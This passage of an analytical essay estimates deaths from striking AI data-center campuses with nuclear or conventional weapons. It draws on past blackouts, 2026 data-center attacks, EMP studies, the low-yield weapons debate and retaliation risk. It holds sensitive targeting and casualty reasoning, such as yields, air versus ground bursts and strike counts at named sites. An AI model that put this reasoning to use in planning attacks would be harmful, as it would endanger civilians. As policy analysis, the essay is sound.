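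Losing a shared plant might not cause a shortage, because the campus would stop using electricity too. If a utility built a plant for a campus and an attack destroyed both, the region would have about as much spare power as before either existed. But if the campus was buying from an older plant that homes already relied on, those homes would lose a supply they had before the campus arrived. Grid operators keep enough power in reserve to cover the sudden loss of a large plant. The danger to distant cities would be greater if an attacker destroyed several plants, or if the damage to lines and substations took weeks to repair.

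### Texas and Spain

At its peak, the Texas outage cut off nearly 4.5 million homes and businesses, according to The Texas Tribune's *At least 57 people died in the Texas winter storm* (2021). In a University of Houston survey, 69 percent of people in the area served by the main Texas grid said they had lost power, for an average of 42 hours. About half had lost running water.

The official death count rose from 57 in March 2021 to 246 the following January, as state epidemiologists linked more deaths to the storm. It may still be much too low. BuzzFeed compared all deaths in Texas with the number expected at that time of year and concluded that the true toll was four or five times the state's count, which was then 151 (Texas Tribune, 2022). That would be about 600 to 750 deaths. Both figures include deaths caused by the storm rather than the outage, since some people would have died of cold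 or on icy roads even if the power had stayed on.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 shows the effect of losing power more clearly because the weather was mild. It lasted about ten hours and affected about 55 million people. Officials attributed eight deaths to it, including four from fires or fumes caused by improvised sources of heat, light or power.

Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) looked for deaths that officials had missed. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, they used records from 2010 to 2024 to estimate how many people would have died that week without the blackout, adjusting for temperature, public holidays and the COVID-19 pandemic. Spain had 167 more deaths than expected over the day of the blackout and the next two days (95 percent range 28 to 300), mainly among women aged 85 and over. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance*,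 which used Spain's routine monitoring system, also found 167 excess deaths, with 84 on the first day after the blackout and 83 on the second.

Portugal had no clear increase in deaths, and neither did Spain when Konstantinoudis and Riou counted the whole week. Some of the people who died may have been so frail that they would have died a few days later anyway. The extra days also add random variation, which could hide a real increase.

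### Puerto Rico and Iraq

On September 20, 2017, Hurricane Maria cut off power to all of Puerto Rico, which had about 3.3 million people. The last neighborhoods to regain power waited about 11 months. For almost a year, the official death count was 64.

*Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore et al., 2018) surveyed 3,299 households about deaths. It estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017, with a wide range of 793 to 8,498 because the sample contained few deaths. The households had gone an average of 84 days without electricity. Respondents attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care.

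Santos-Lozada and Howard (2018) used death registrations instead and counted 1,139 excess deaths over a similar period. Researchers at George Washington University extended the count to February 2018 and allowed for the many people who had left the island. Their estimate of 2,975 became the official toll. All three figures include deaths from wind, floods and blocked roads.

Iraq is the only one of these cases in which an enemy destroyed the grid. American-led bombing in January and February 1991 cut Iraq's electricity generation to about 4 percent of its prewar level. Water treatment and sewage pumping failed across a country of about 18 million people, and cholera, typhoid and other diarrheal diseases spread. By May, generation had recovered to only about a quarter of its prewar level.

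In August and September 1991, an international team surveyed households across Iraq. *Effect of the Gulf War on Infant and Child Mortality in Iraq* (Ascherio et al., 1992) used the results to estimate that over 46,900 more children than normal had died between January and August. The demographer Beth Daponte later estimated that poor health conditions after the bombing killed about 111,000 people of all ages in 1991.

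These numbers are the most disputed of the four cases. Trade sanctions had begun the previous August, and uprisings followed the war, so nobody can say how many of the deaths were caused by the loss of electricity. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017) argue that later surveys show no major rise in Iraqi child mortality after 1990, and that the Iraqi government manipulated a well-known 1999 survey. They mainly dispute the claim that sanctions killed hundreds of thousands of children, but the later surveys also cast doubt on the estimates for 1991.

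### A rough death rate

To compare these outages, the table uses person-weeks. One million people without power for a week make one million person-weeks, as do two million people without power for half a week. The rates are rough calculations:

deaths per million people per week = deaths ÷ millions of person-weeks

| Outage | Millions of person-weeks | Deaths | Deaths per million people per week |
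|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2021 | 4.5 | 246–750 | 55–170 |
| Spain, 2025 | 2.7 | 28–300 | 10–110 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 40 | 1,139–4,645 | 30–120 |
| Iraq, January–August 1991, children only | 580 | 46,900 | 80 |

The Iraqi rate is too low because it is calculated as if everyone had been without power for the whole period. Daponte's estimate for all ages gives about 120.

An estimate of 100 deaths per million people per week, with a range of 30 to 200, fits these cases fairly well. In a rich country, about 170 people per million die in an ordinary week, so 100 more would be a large increase. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite a finding that non-accidental deaths rose by about 25 percent during the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, which would add about 40 per million per week. The low end of the range may therefore be more accurate for short outages in good weather.

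The four cases agree partly by luck. Old people died of cold in Texas, while young children died of infections in Iraq. Each death toll, except perhaps Spain's, includes deaths from other causes, and Spain's has a very wide range. As an outage continues, the death rate could also fall as people leave or find generators, or rise as fuel and medicines run out.

In all four cases, some help came from places that still had power. After a nuclear strike, rescuers might be treating burn victims elsewhere or waiting for fallout to decay, so the rate could be higher than any in the table.

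### What happened when data centers were attacked

A strike on a data center can also interrupt services people use every day. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a count of at least 27 attacks on data centers in 2026 as of October 17. All used conventional weapons.

The Iranian strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers in March interrupted banking, payments and transport. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* reports that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank lost its mobile app and call center. Two other large banks had delays or interruptions, two payment companies had outages, and the ride and delivery app Careem went down. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank told customers to visit a branch, which was hard for laborers who use their phones to get their wages and send money home. Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026)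 reports that Amazon did not disclose whether any staff were hurt. In September, Amazon said that it could not recover data held only at two of the sites, but that most customers had restarted elsewhere from copies (Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*).

Russia attacked several data centers in Kyiv in late September. One strike disrupted internet service for about 100,000 households. Another hit an office building that housed a data center and killed four people, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). Rescuers found three of the dead in the parking lot outside. The data center's owner, Datagroup, said that none of its employees were hurt and that backup sites kept its services running. Ukraine's foreign minister said the attacks had disrupted air-raid warnings on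 mobile phones. That could lead to deaths in a later attack, though nobody seems to have linked a death to the disruption.

Ukraine retaliated between October 8 and 11 by striking three of the six data centers of Yandex, a company that provides search, taxis, payments and cloud computing to much of Russia. Two of the sites shut down completely. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Yandex's cloud business had about 64,000 customers. Yandex did not say how many of them lost service. It said no employees were injured at one of the sites, in Kaluga.

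Some users could not access the money in their Yandex Pay accounts. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) quotes a complaint from one user who said he had nothing left for food. Yandex partly restored the service on October 13. The strikes also caused problems for users of Pulkovo airport's online services and interrupted taxi and food orders in several neighboring countries.

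The most serious health effect was on people with diabetes. The Insider's *Diabetes patients in Russia lose access to glucose-monitoring apps* (2026) describes failures in services that show a patient's blood sugar on a phone and let parents follow a child's readings remotely. Without those readings, a parent may miss a dangerous drop, and some automatic insulin systems stop working. One manufacturer told patients to use ordinary blood glucose meters until the service returned, so those who had a meter could still check their blood sugar.

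There appear to be no reports of deaths from the lost services in Russia or the Gulf, or of widespread failures of hospitals or ambulance services. The outages were mostly a temporary inconvenience for many Russians, according to The Moscow Times' *From Banking to Taxis, Ukraine’s Data Center Strikes Disrupt Everyday Life* (2026). But a few deaths could easily have gone unnoticed. The Spanish blackout, for example, killed many more people than officials first identified.

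The three Yandex sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, less than a tenth of the computing load at Colossus 2 in Memphis. But the harm to civilians depends more on what a site does than on how much power it uses. Destroying a campus that only trains AI models could leave bank payments unaffected, while destroying many of Northern Virginia's cloud data centers at once could cut off services that banks and hospitals rely on, along with the backups.

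### A burst high above the atmosphere

An attacker could also explode a nuclear weapon so high that neither blast nor heat would harm people on the ground. Gamma rays would knock electrons loose in the upper atmosphere and create an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of electric and magnetic fields over a very wide area. The first part of the pulse lasts less than a millionth of a second and can damage electronics. A slower part lasts for minutes and drives currents through long power lines, much as a solar storm does. An explosion near the ground also produces a pulse, but its strongest effects mostly occur where blast and fire would do more harm.

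The evidence on how high-altitude nuclear explosions affect electrical systems comes mainly from tests in 1962. A 1.4-megaton American explosion 400 km above the Pacific put out some streetlights in Honolulu, about 1,400 km away, but the city kept its power. Soviet tests over Kazakhstan damaged a long telephone line and reportedly started a fire at a power plant. Modern grids depend far more on electronics, so these tests are not conclusive evidence of what would happen now.

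The congressional Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Commission warned in *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008) that a long loss of power could be catastrophic and that many people might eventually die, but the report did not estimate how many. At a hearing that year, a congressman asked the commission's chairman, William Graham, about a novel in which 90 percent of Americans die within a year of an EMP attack. Graham said the figure was in the correct range, because a mainly rural economy without modern infrastructure might support about 30 million people.

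The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization funded largely by electric utilities, reached a much milder conclusion in *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse and the Bulk Power System* (2019). It found that one high-altitude explosion could black out several states but would not bring down the whole national grid. EPRI expected few large transformers to fail from overheating. It expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts if utilities protected their electronics against the first part of the pulse.

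Supporters of the commission replied that EPRI had assumed weaker fields than the commission recommended. EPRI also concentrated on the transmission system, so its results are less informative about damage to power plants, waterworks and telephones. Utilities fund EPRI and would have to pay for much of the protection, which gives them a reason to prefer a low estimate. But EPRI's estimate is still much better supported than the 90 percent figure, which is based on the assumption that almost nothing gets repaired for a year and little food arrives from abroad.

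At the rate of 100 deaths per million people per week, a two-week outage affecting 60 million people would kill about 12,000. If the whole United States lost power for a year, the same rate would give about 1.7 million deaths, compared with about 300 million under Graham's figure. The rate is unreliable for a year-long national blackout because it comes from outages in which food and repair crews could still arrive from elsewhere. A blackout that long and widespread could cause famine, and the four outages can't be used to estimate how many people would die from it.

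### When could lost power kill more people than the explosion?

For a strike on a campus itself, the answer depends mainly on how many people live nearby. The table shows how many people would have to lose power for four weeks for indirect deaths to equal those from blast and fire among nearby residents. These rough calculations assume an air burst, the overpressure model and 100 indirect deaths per million people per week.

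| Campus or area | 100 kilotons | 1 megaton |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperion | 0.9 million | 4.5 million |
| New Carlisle | 2.5–8 million | 13–38 million |
| Colossus 2 | 21–58 million | 110–250 million |
| Northern Virginia | 40–80 million | 210–380 million |

A rate of 200 would require half as many people, and a rate of 30 more than three times as many.

Around Memphis or in Northern Virginia, the explosion would almost certainly kill more people than the outage. At Hyperion, a month-long blackout in one large city could kill as many people as the smaller weapon would kill among residents. Matching the resident deaths from the larger weapon would take an outage affecting about as many people as live in Louisiana. If 5,000 construction workers were also on the site, an outage would have to affect about 13 million people to match the deaths from the smaller weapon and 17 million to match those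 from the larger one.

One strike on a remote campus would probably not leave that many people without power for a month, because operators could bring in electricity from undamaged plants. Several strikes in the same region could, especially if ground bursts made it unsafe for repair crews to work. The neighboring utilities that normally send help might have lost their own plants.

Building data centers far from cities does little to prevent these deaths, because the people at risk live wherever the grid supplies power. A company could reduce the danger by giving its campus a power supply that no homes depend on. If the campus shares power plants and lines with a distant city, residents far outside the range of blast and fallout could still die when the heating and water fail.

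## Could a nuclear strike on AI campuses be kept small?

A single low-yield air burst over an isolated campus might kill fewer than a hundred people if most people in the area had left in time. But setting back a country's AI program by years would probably take attacks on several dozen sites. By a rough calculation that excludes deaths from any retaliation, forty 15-kiloton air bursts at isolated sites would kill about 4,000 residents, and forty 1-megaton bursts at sites like today's largest campuses could kill almost two million.

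### The most favorable case

Suppose an attacker picks one campus as isolated as Hyperion in Louisiana. The attacker warns the public, waits for dry weather and detonates a 15-kiloton weapon high enough to leave little local fallout.

Without the warning, about 100 residents would die. About 400 live within 3 km, where the blast could still damage houses, and they could drive away quickly. The warning would matter more to the construction crew, which could number 5,000. In Northern Virginia, roughly 19,000 to 32,000 residents live within the same distance, and evacuating them would take much longer.

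Yields can also be much lower than 15 kilotons. *Should Nuclear Weapons Be Made Less Lethal?* (von Hippel, 2023) reports that some American bombs and cruise missile warheads have yields that can be set as low as 0.3 kilotons. By the cube-root rule, the blast from such a weapon would kill about as many people as live in 0.6 square km, an area much smaller than a large campus. Initial radiation would probably reach farther than the blast at that yield, but in open country it would reach few homes.

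A nuclear strike with very few civilian deaths is physically possible. The warning is the least plausible part of this scenario, because it would give the other side time to put its nuclear forces on alert. The government receiving it would also have to trust the attacker's claim that only one weapon was coming.

### The argument for low yields

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued for years that nuclear weapons no longer have to cause mass slaughter. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (Lieber and Press, 2016) contends that accurate weapons allow attacks that create almost no fallout and so kill far fewer people. They write about attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces, not on data centers.

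American nuclear weapons can now be much less powerful and more accurate than those of the early Cold War. Sagan and Weiner (2021) compare the Polaris missile of 1960 with a current American bomb. The Polaris carried a 600-kiloton warhead, and half the time it would have landed more than 1.1 miles (1.8 km) from its target. The current bomb reportedly has a setting of about 2 percent of the Hiroshima yield and usually lands within 100 feet (30 m) of its target. By rough calculation, the Polaris warhead would expose about 160 times as much ground to a given blast pressure as the current bomb at that setting.

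In a 2009 Foreign Affairs article, Lieber and Press quantified the argument by modeling an American attack on China's 20 missile silos. *The Counterforce Fantasy*, a critical response by Lodal, gives their estimate as fewer than 700 deaths. Lieber and Press replied that the toll would stay below 1,000 even if the silos were stronger than they had assumed. They also wrote that high-yield strikes would kill millions whatever the target.

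That works out to between 35 and 50 deaths per silo. The later fallout study of China's new silos, based on two 300-kiloton ground bursts on each, implies about 17,000 deaths per silo even with people in shelter. The attacks differ in size and place, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but a reduction of several hundred times is plausible, and most of it comes from avoiding fallout.

The low figure holds only if the weapons are small, explode in the air, and land where the attacker intends, and if few people live near the targets. It also covers only 20 targets, and China has since built hundreds more.

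In the exchange that Lodal opened, critics Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Ivan Oelrich doubted that any war planner would accept such an attack. They said American missile warheads have high yields partly because planners want to be certain of success. If they are right, a government would not order the attack that kills 700 people. In 1976, Drell and von Hippel made much the same complaint about the Pentagon's low estimates.

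The yields of the weapons in service partly support the critics. Von Hippel puts the average yield of American warheads at 200 kilotons and reports that more than 98 percent of the warheads on American ballistic missiles have fixed yields of 90 to 455 kilotons. By rough calculation, a 200-kiloton air burst would kill about 560 residents around Hyperion and 14,000 to 36,000 around Colossus 2 in Memphis. About a quarter of deployed American warheads have a low-yield setting, but nearly all of those are bombs or cruise missile warheads.

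### Near a city and far from one

The best published comparison of urban and remote targets is the National Research Council's 2005 study of earth-penetrating weapons. Its estimates ranged from hundreds of casualties to more than a million, depending on the target, the yield, the wind and the shelter people had. The table gives deaths from one 300-kiloton weapon, including later deaths from cancer. Each range reflects only differences in wind direction.

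| Place of the explosion | Full range of deaths | Middle half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 km from the center of a city of 3 million | 1 to 2 million | 1.1 to 1.6 million |
| 30 km northwest of that point | 50,000 to nearly 2 million | 60,000 to 900,000 |
| 13 km from a small town and 60 km from the nearest city | 15,000 to 800,000 | 20,000 to 90,000 |

The middle row is probably the most useful for AI campuses, since several of the largest are on the outskirts of a big city. Depending on the weather, an explosion 30 km from the center could kill as many people as one near it, or a small fraction of that number, so an attacker counting on the low figure would have to rely on a forecast.

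Lowering the yield generally reduces casualties by a larger factor at remote targets than in cities. The council compared a 10-kiloton weapon with a 250-kiloton one. In Washington, D.C., the larger weapon caused about eight times as many casualties. At the target near the small town, it killed 16 times as many people on average, and between 4 and 40 times as many depending on the wind. Even the 10-kiloton weapon could kill about 15,000 people there in unfavorable winds.

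These figures would be much too high for an air burst over a data center, which stands above ground. The council was studying targets deep underground, such as a command bunker, so every weapon in its calculations exploded at the surface or a few meters below it, which produces heavy fallout. The calculations also assumed that everyone was outdoors. At the remote targets, fallout was the only effect of a low-yield explosion that could reach a town, so without it the nearby towns would have been largely safe from a small weapon.

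The council's numbers are still a fair guide to what could happen if a weapon exploded lower than intended. They would also be more relevant if companies or governments moved AI computing underground. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney think a sufficiently motivated military project might do this. Moving underground would protect the computers from ordinary bombs, but an attacker might then use ground bursts, which would be much worse for people downwind.

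### How many sites?

Destroying one campus would not stop a national AI program for long. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the owner can rebuild it or move the training to another site.

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how much later the United States or China would reach superintelligence if it lost part of its computing power, usually between 50 and 90 percent. The model starts with forecasts of how much computing power each country will have and how quickly better software will make that power go further. Some versions also include attacks on chip factories or the continued destruction of new data centers as they open.

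An attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by no more than about three years in any of the scenarios. The attacked country keeps adding computing power, more each year than the last. It can also take over the surviving computers for its leading project, which nearly cancels the effect of some attacks. Even these short delays require strikes on several dozen data centers and chip factories.

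The result depends heavily on the forecasts and on the assumption that AI will speed up its own development. In the model, the attacked country also keeps building on schedule. Investors and insurers might refuse to fund or insure new data centers after an attack, which would lengthen the delay unless the government stepped in. Data on China are limited, so its share of the world's computing power is partly a guess. The estimate of the number of targets is rougher than the estimate of the delay, because the model uses percentages of computing power rather than a list of sites. The model does not estimate deaths.

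An attacker might launch a single strike to frighten the other government into stopping its AI program. The immediate death toll could be small, but the plan would work only if the other government gave in, and it would still have nearly all its computers and all its nuclear weapons.

### Adding up the deaths

The totals below are rough calculations for one, ten and forty sites, using the per-site estimates for residents killed by an air burst. Forty stands in for "several dozen". Chip factories are left out, although many are in or near cities. There are three mixes of sites:

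- **All isolated:** every site is like Hyperion.
- **Mostly isolated:** of every ten sites, seven are like Hyperion, two are like New Carlisle in Indiana, and one is like Colossus 2.
- **Like today's largest:** of every ten sites, two are like Hyperion, two like New Carlisle, four like Abilene in Texas, and two like Colossus 2. This roughly matches the surroundings of the five American campuses with the greatest planned capacity.

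| Sites | 15 kilotons | 100 kilotons | 1 megaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, isolated | 100 | 350 | 1,800 |
| Ten, all isolated | 1,000 | 3,500 | 18,000 |
| Ten, mostly isolated | 2,400–9,100 | 13,000–32,000 | 66,000–140,000 |
| Ten, like today's largest | 3,900–30,000 | 23,000–105,000 | 120,000–470,000 |
| Forty, all isolated | 4,000 | 14,000 | 72,000 |
| Forty, mostly isolated | 10,000–36,000 | 51,000–130,000 | 260,000–570,000 |
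| Forty, like today's largest | 16,000–120,000 | 91,000–420,000 | 470,000–1.9 million |

The ranges are wider than they should be, because the low end is the sum of all the low estimates and the high end is the sum of all the high ones. The true densities are unlikely to be at the same extreme everywhere.

In the mix of mostly isolated sites, the one site in ten beside a large city accounts for roughly two-thirds of the deaths. Replacing it with a site like Hyperion would cut the deaths from ten 1-megaton explosions from 66,000–140,000 to about 24,000–44,000. Moving one of the isolated sites farther from people would save at most 1,800 lives. A single 1-megaton explosion over Northern Virginia would kill more residents than forty such explosions at isolated sites.

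The table also leaves out people working on the campuses. If each of forty sites had 1,000 workers, they would add 40,000 deaths, nearly three times the number of residents killed by forty 100-kiloton weapons at isolated sites. American nuclear planners have left out workers before. According to von Hippel, a review that Dick Cheney ordered in 1989 as defense secretary found that planners had worked around limits on striking densely populated areas, in part by counting people only where they lived at night.

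With more sites, there are also more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each strike had a 5 percent chance of going badly, perhaps because the weapon landed near a town or exploded too low. The 5 percent is invented for illustration. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.95^(number of sites)

If each strike independently has a 5 percent chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is 40 percent for ten sites and 87 percent for forty. An attacker might reasonably hope that a single strike goes as planned, but not that all forty do.

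### Would anyone need a nuclear weapon?

Conventional weapons would usually kill far fewer people. One of the Russian strikes on Kyiv's data centers killed four people, while the smallest nuclear total in the table is 100 deaths.

Lieber and Press argue that conventional weapons could not replace nuclear ones in strikes on hardened and mobile nuclear forces, but they concede that conventional weapons are sufficient "against ordinary targets". A data center is an ordinary target in this sense, so their argument for low-yield nuclear weapons gives little support to using one on an AI campus.

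Sagan and Weiner argue that the law of armed conflict requires the United States to use conventional weapons, or the lowest nuclear yield possible, against any legitimate military target. The law also forbids deliberate attacks on civilian objects, so a campus that mainly serves businesses and consumers might not be a lawful target for any weapon. The American government has said since 2013 that these rules apply to its nuclear plans. But a former commander quoted by von Hippel said that in practice planners limited civilian harm only as far as was "consistent with achieving objectives".

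A government might still choose a nuclear weapon because its conventional forces can't reach a campus deep inside the other country, or because it wants the shock of a nuclear explosion. Von Hippel recounts that in the 2000s a head of US Strategic Command, which plans nuclear attacks, rejected a proposal to put conventional warheads on some long-range missiles, arguing that they would not have the same psychological impact. But an attacker who wants that shock can hardly expect the other side to treat the strike as a minor event.

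### Retaliation

An article in the policy journal American Affairs estimates the casualties a Chinese counterattack could cause in the United States. It assumes that American defenses stop a fifth of the missiles and that forty 300-kiloton warheads reach major cities. Using NUKEMAP, it calculates about 8 million immediate deaths, or 200,000 per city, and 16 million serious injuries. NUKEMAP's count excludes fallout and fire, so the real toll would probably be higher.

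Forty 1-megaton weapons on isolated campuses would kill about 72,000 residents. Forty weapons aimed at cities, each with less than a third of that yield, would kill more than a hundred times as many. If both attacks occurred, the campus deaths would be a small part of the total, and efforts to reduce them would have made little difference to it.

Retaliation on that scale is not certain. The government under attack would know that destroying the attacker's cities would invite the destruction of its own, so it might instead answer with a similar strike on the attacker's campuses or with conventional forces. A low death toll would give it some reason to hold back, which is the best argument that a small strike might not escalate.

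There are also reasons to expect a small strike to escalate. Von Hippel writes that every nuclear-armed state recognizes the line between conventional and nuclear war, but that beyond it "there is no clear line this side of Armageddon". The defenders would have to decide how to respond while missiles were in the air, without knowing their yields or how many would follow. James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst who took part in the exchange that Lodal opened, warned that fear of losing its nuclear weapons to low-yield strikes would encourage a country to launch more of its weapons at the start. A strike on AI campuses could raise the same fear if the victim thought its missiles were next.

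The danger begins well before anyone uses a nuclear weapon. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think China's leaders might rather risk American dominance in AI than nuclear war.

### Does remoteness invite an attack?

Putting AI campuses in remote areas would save lives in an attack, but it may also make an attack easier to order, because the leader ordering it would expect to kill fewer people. Press (2023) writes in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that inhibitions against attacking nuclear forces could similarly weaken as conventional weapons become able to destroy those forces with fewer civilian deaths.

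Low-yield warheads have caused the same dispute. When the Trump administration proposed putting some on submarine missiles in 2018, critics said they would make it easier to go from conventional to nuclear war. Von Hippel disagrees, arguing that a state that threatens to use nuclear weapons will probably do so because it is losing a conventional war, and that the United States already had about 1,000 weapons with low-yield settings.

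His reasoning applies fairly well to AI campuses. A government willing to start a nuclear war over a rival's AI would have to believe its survival was at stake. It might care little whether the strike killed 2,000 people or 100,000. If so, building a campus near a city would do little to discourage an attack and would make it much deadlier.

Leaders sometimes care about civilian deaths. After the bombing of Nagasaki, Harry Truman refused to authorize a third atomic bomb because he did not like the idea of "killing all those kids", though he had already allowed two. Civilians near the targets did not much deter Cold War planners. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, whom von Hippel quotes, wrote in 2020 that the American plan had around 1,500 aimpoints, many hundreds of them inside large Russian and Chinese cities.

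Using residents as a shield is also hard to defend morally. The people of Memphis or Ashburn did not agree to protect a company's computers with their lives. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. A supporter of urban siting could answer that the residents benefit too, if their presence prevents a war that would have killed them anyway. This is possible, but only if an attacker willing to consider a nuclear strike would call it off to spare the residents.

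The disagreement can be put as a simple formula:

expected deaths = chance of an attack × deaths if it happens

A 1-megaton air burst would kill 45 to 80 times as many residents in Northern Virginia as at Hyperion. Building in remote places would therefore increase expected deaths only if it made an attack at least 45 times as likely. If 5,000 workers at each place are also counted, that threshold falls to between 13 and 22 times. Either increase seems very unlikely.

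The risk of retaliation makes the relative difference between the two sites much smaller. Suppose a strike on either had a 10 percent chance of leading to a counterattack that killed 8 million people. That would add 800,000 expected deaths to each site's total, bringing them to about 802,000 for Hyperion and 880,000 to 950,000 for Northern Virginia. Hyperion's advantage would then disappear if an attack there were only 10 to 18 percent more likely than one on Northern Virginia.

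This assumes that the chance of retaliation is the same in both places. If fewer deaths at Hyperion lowered that chance from 10 percent to 9, expected deaths would fall by another 80,000, which is about the low estimate of direct deaths in Northern Virginia. However, nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely enough to distinguish 10 percent from 9.
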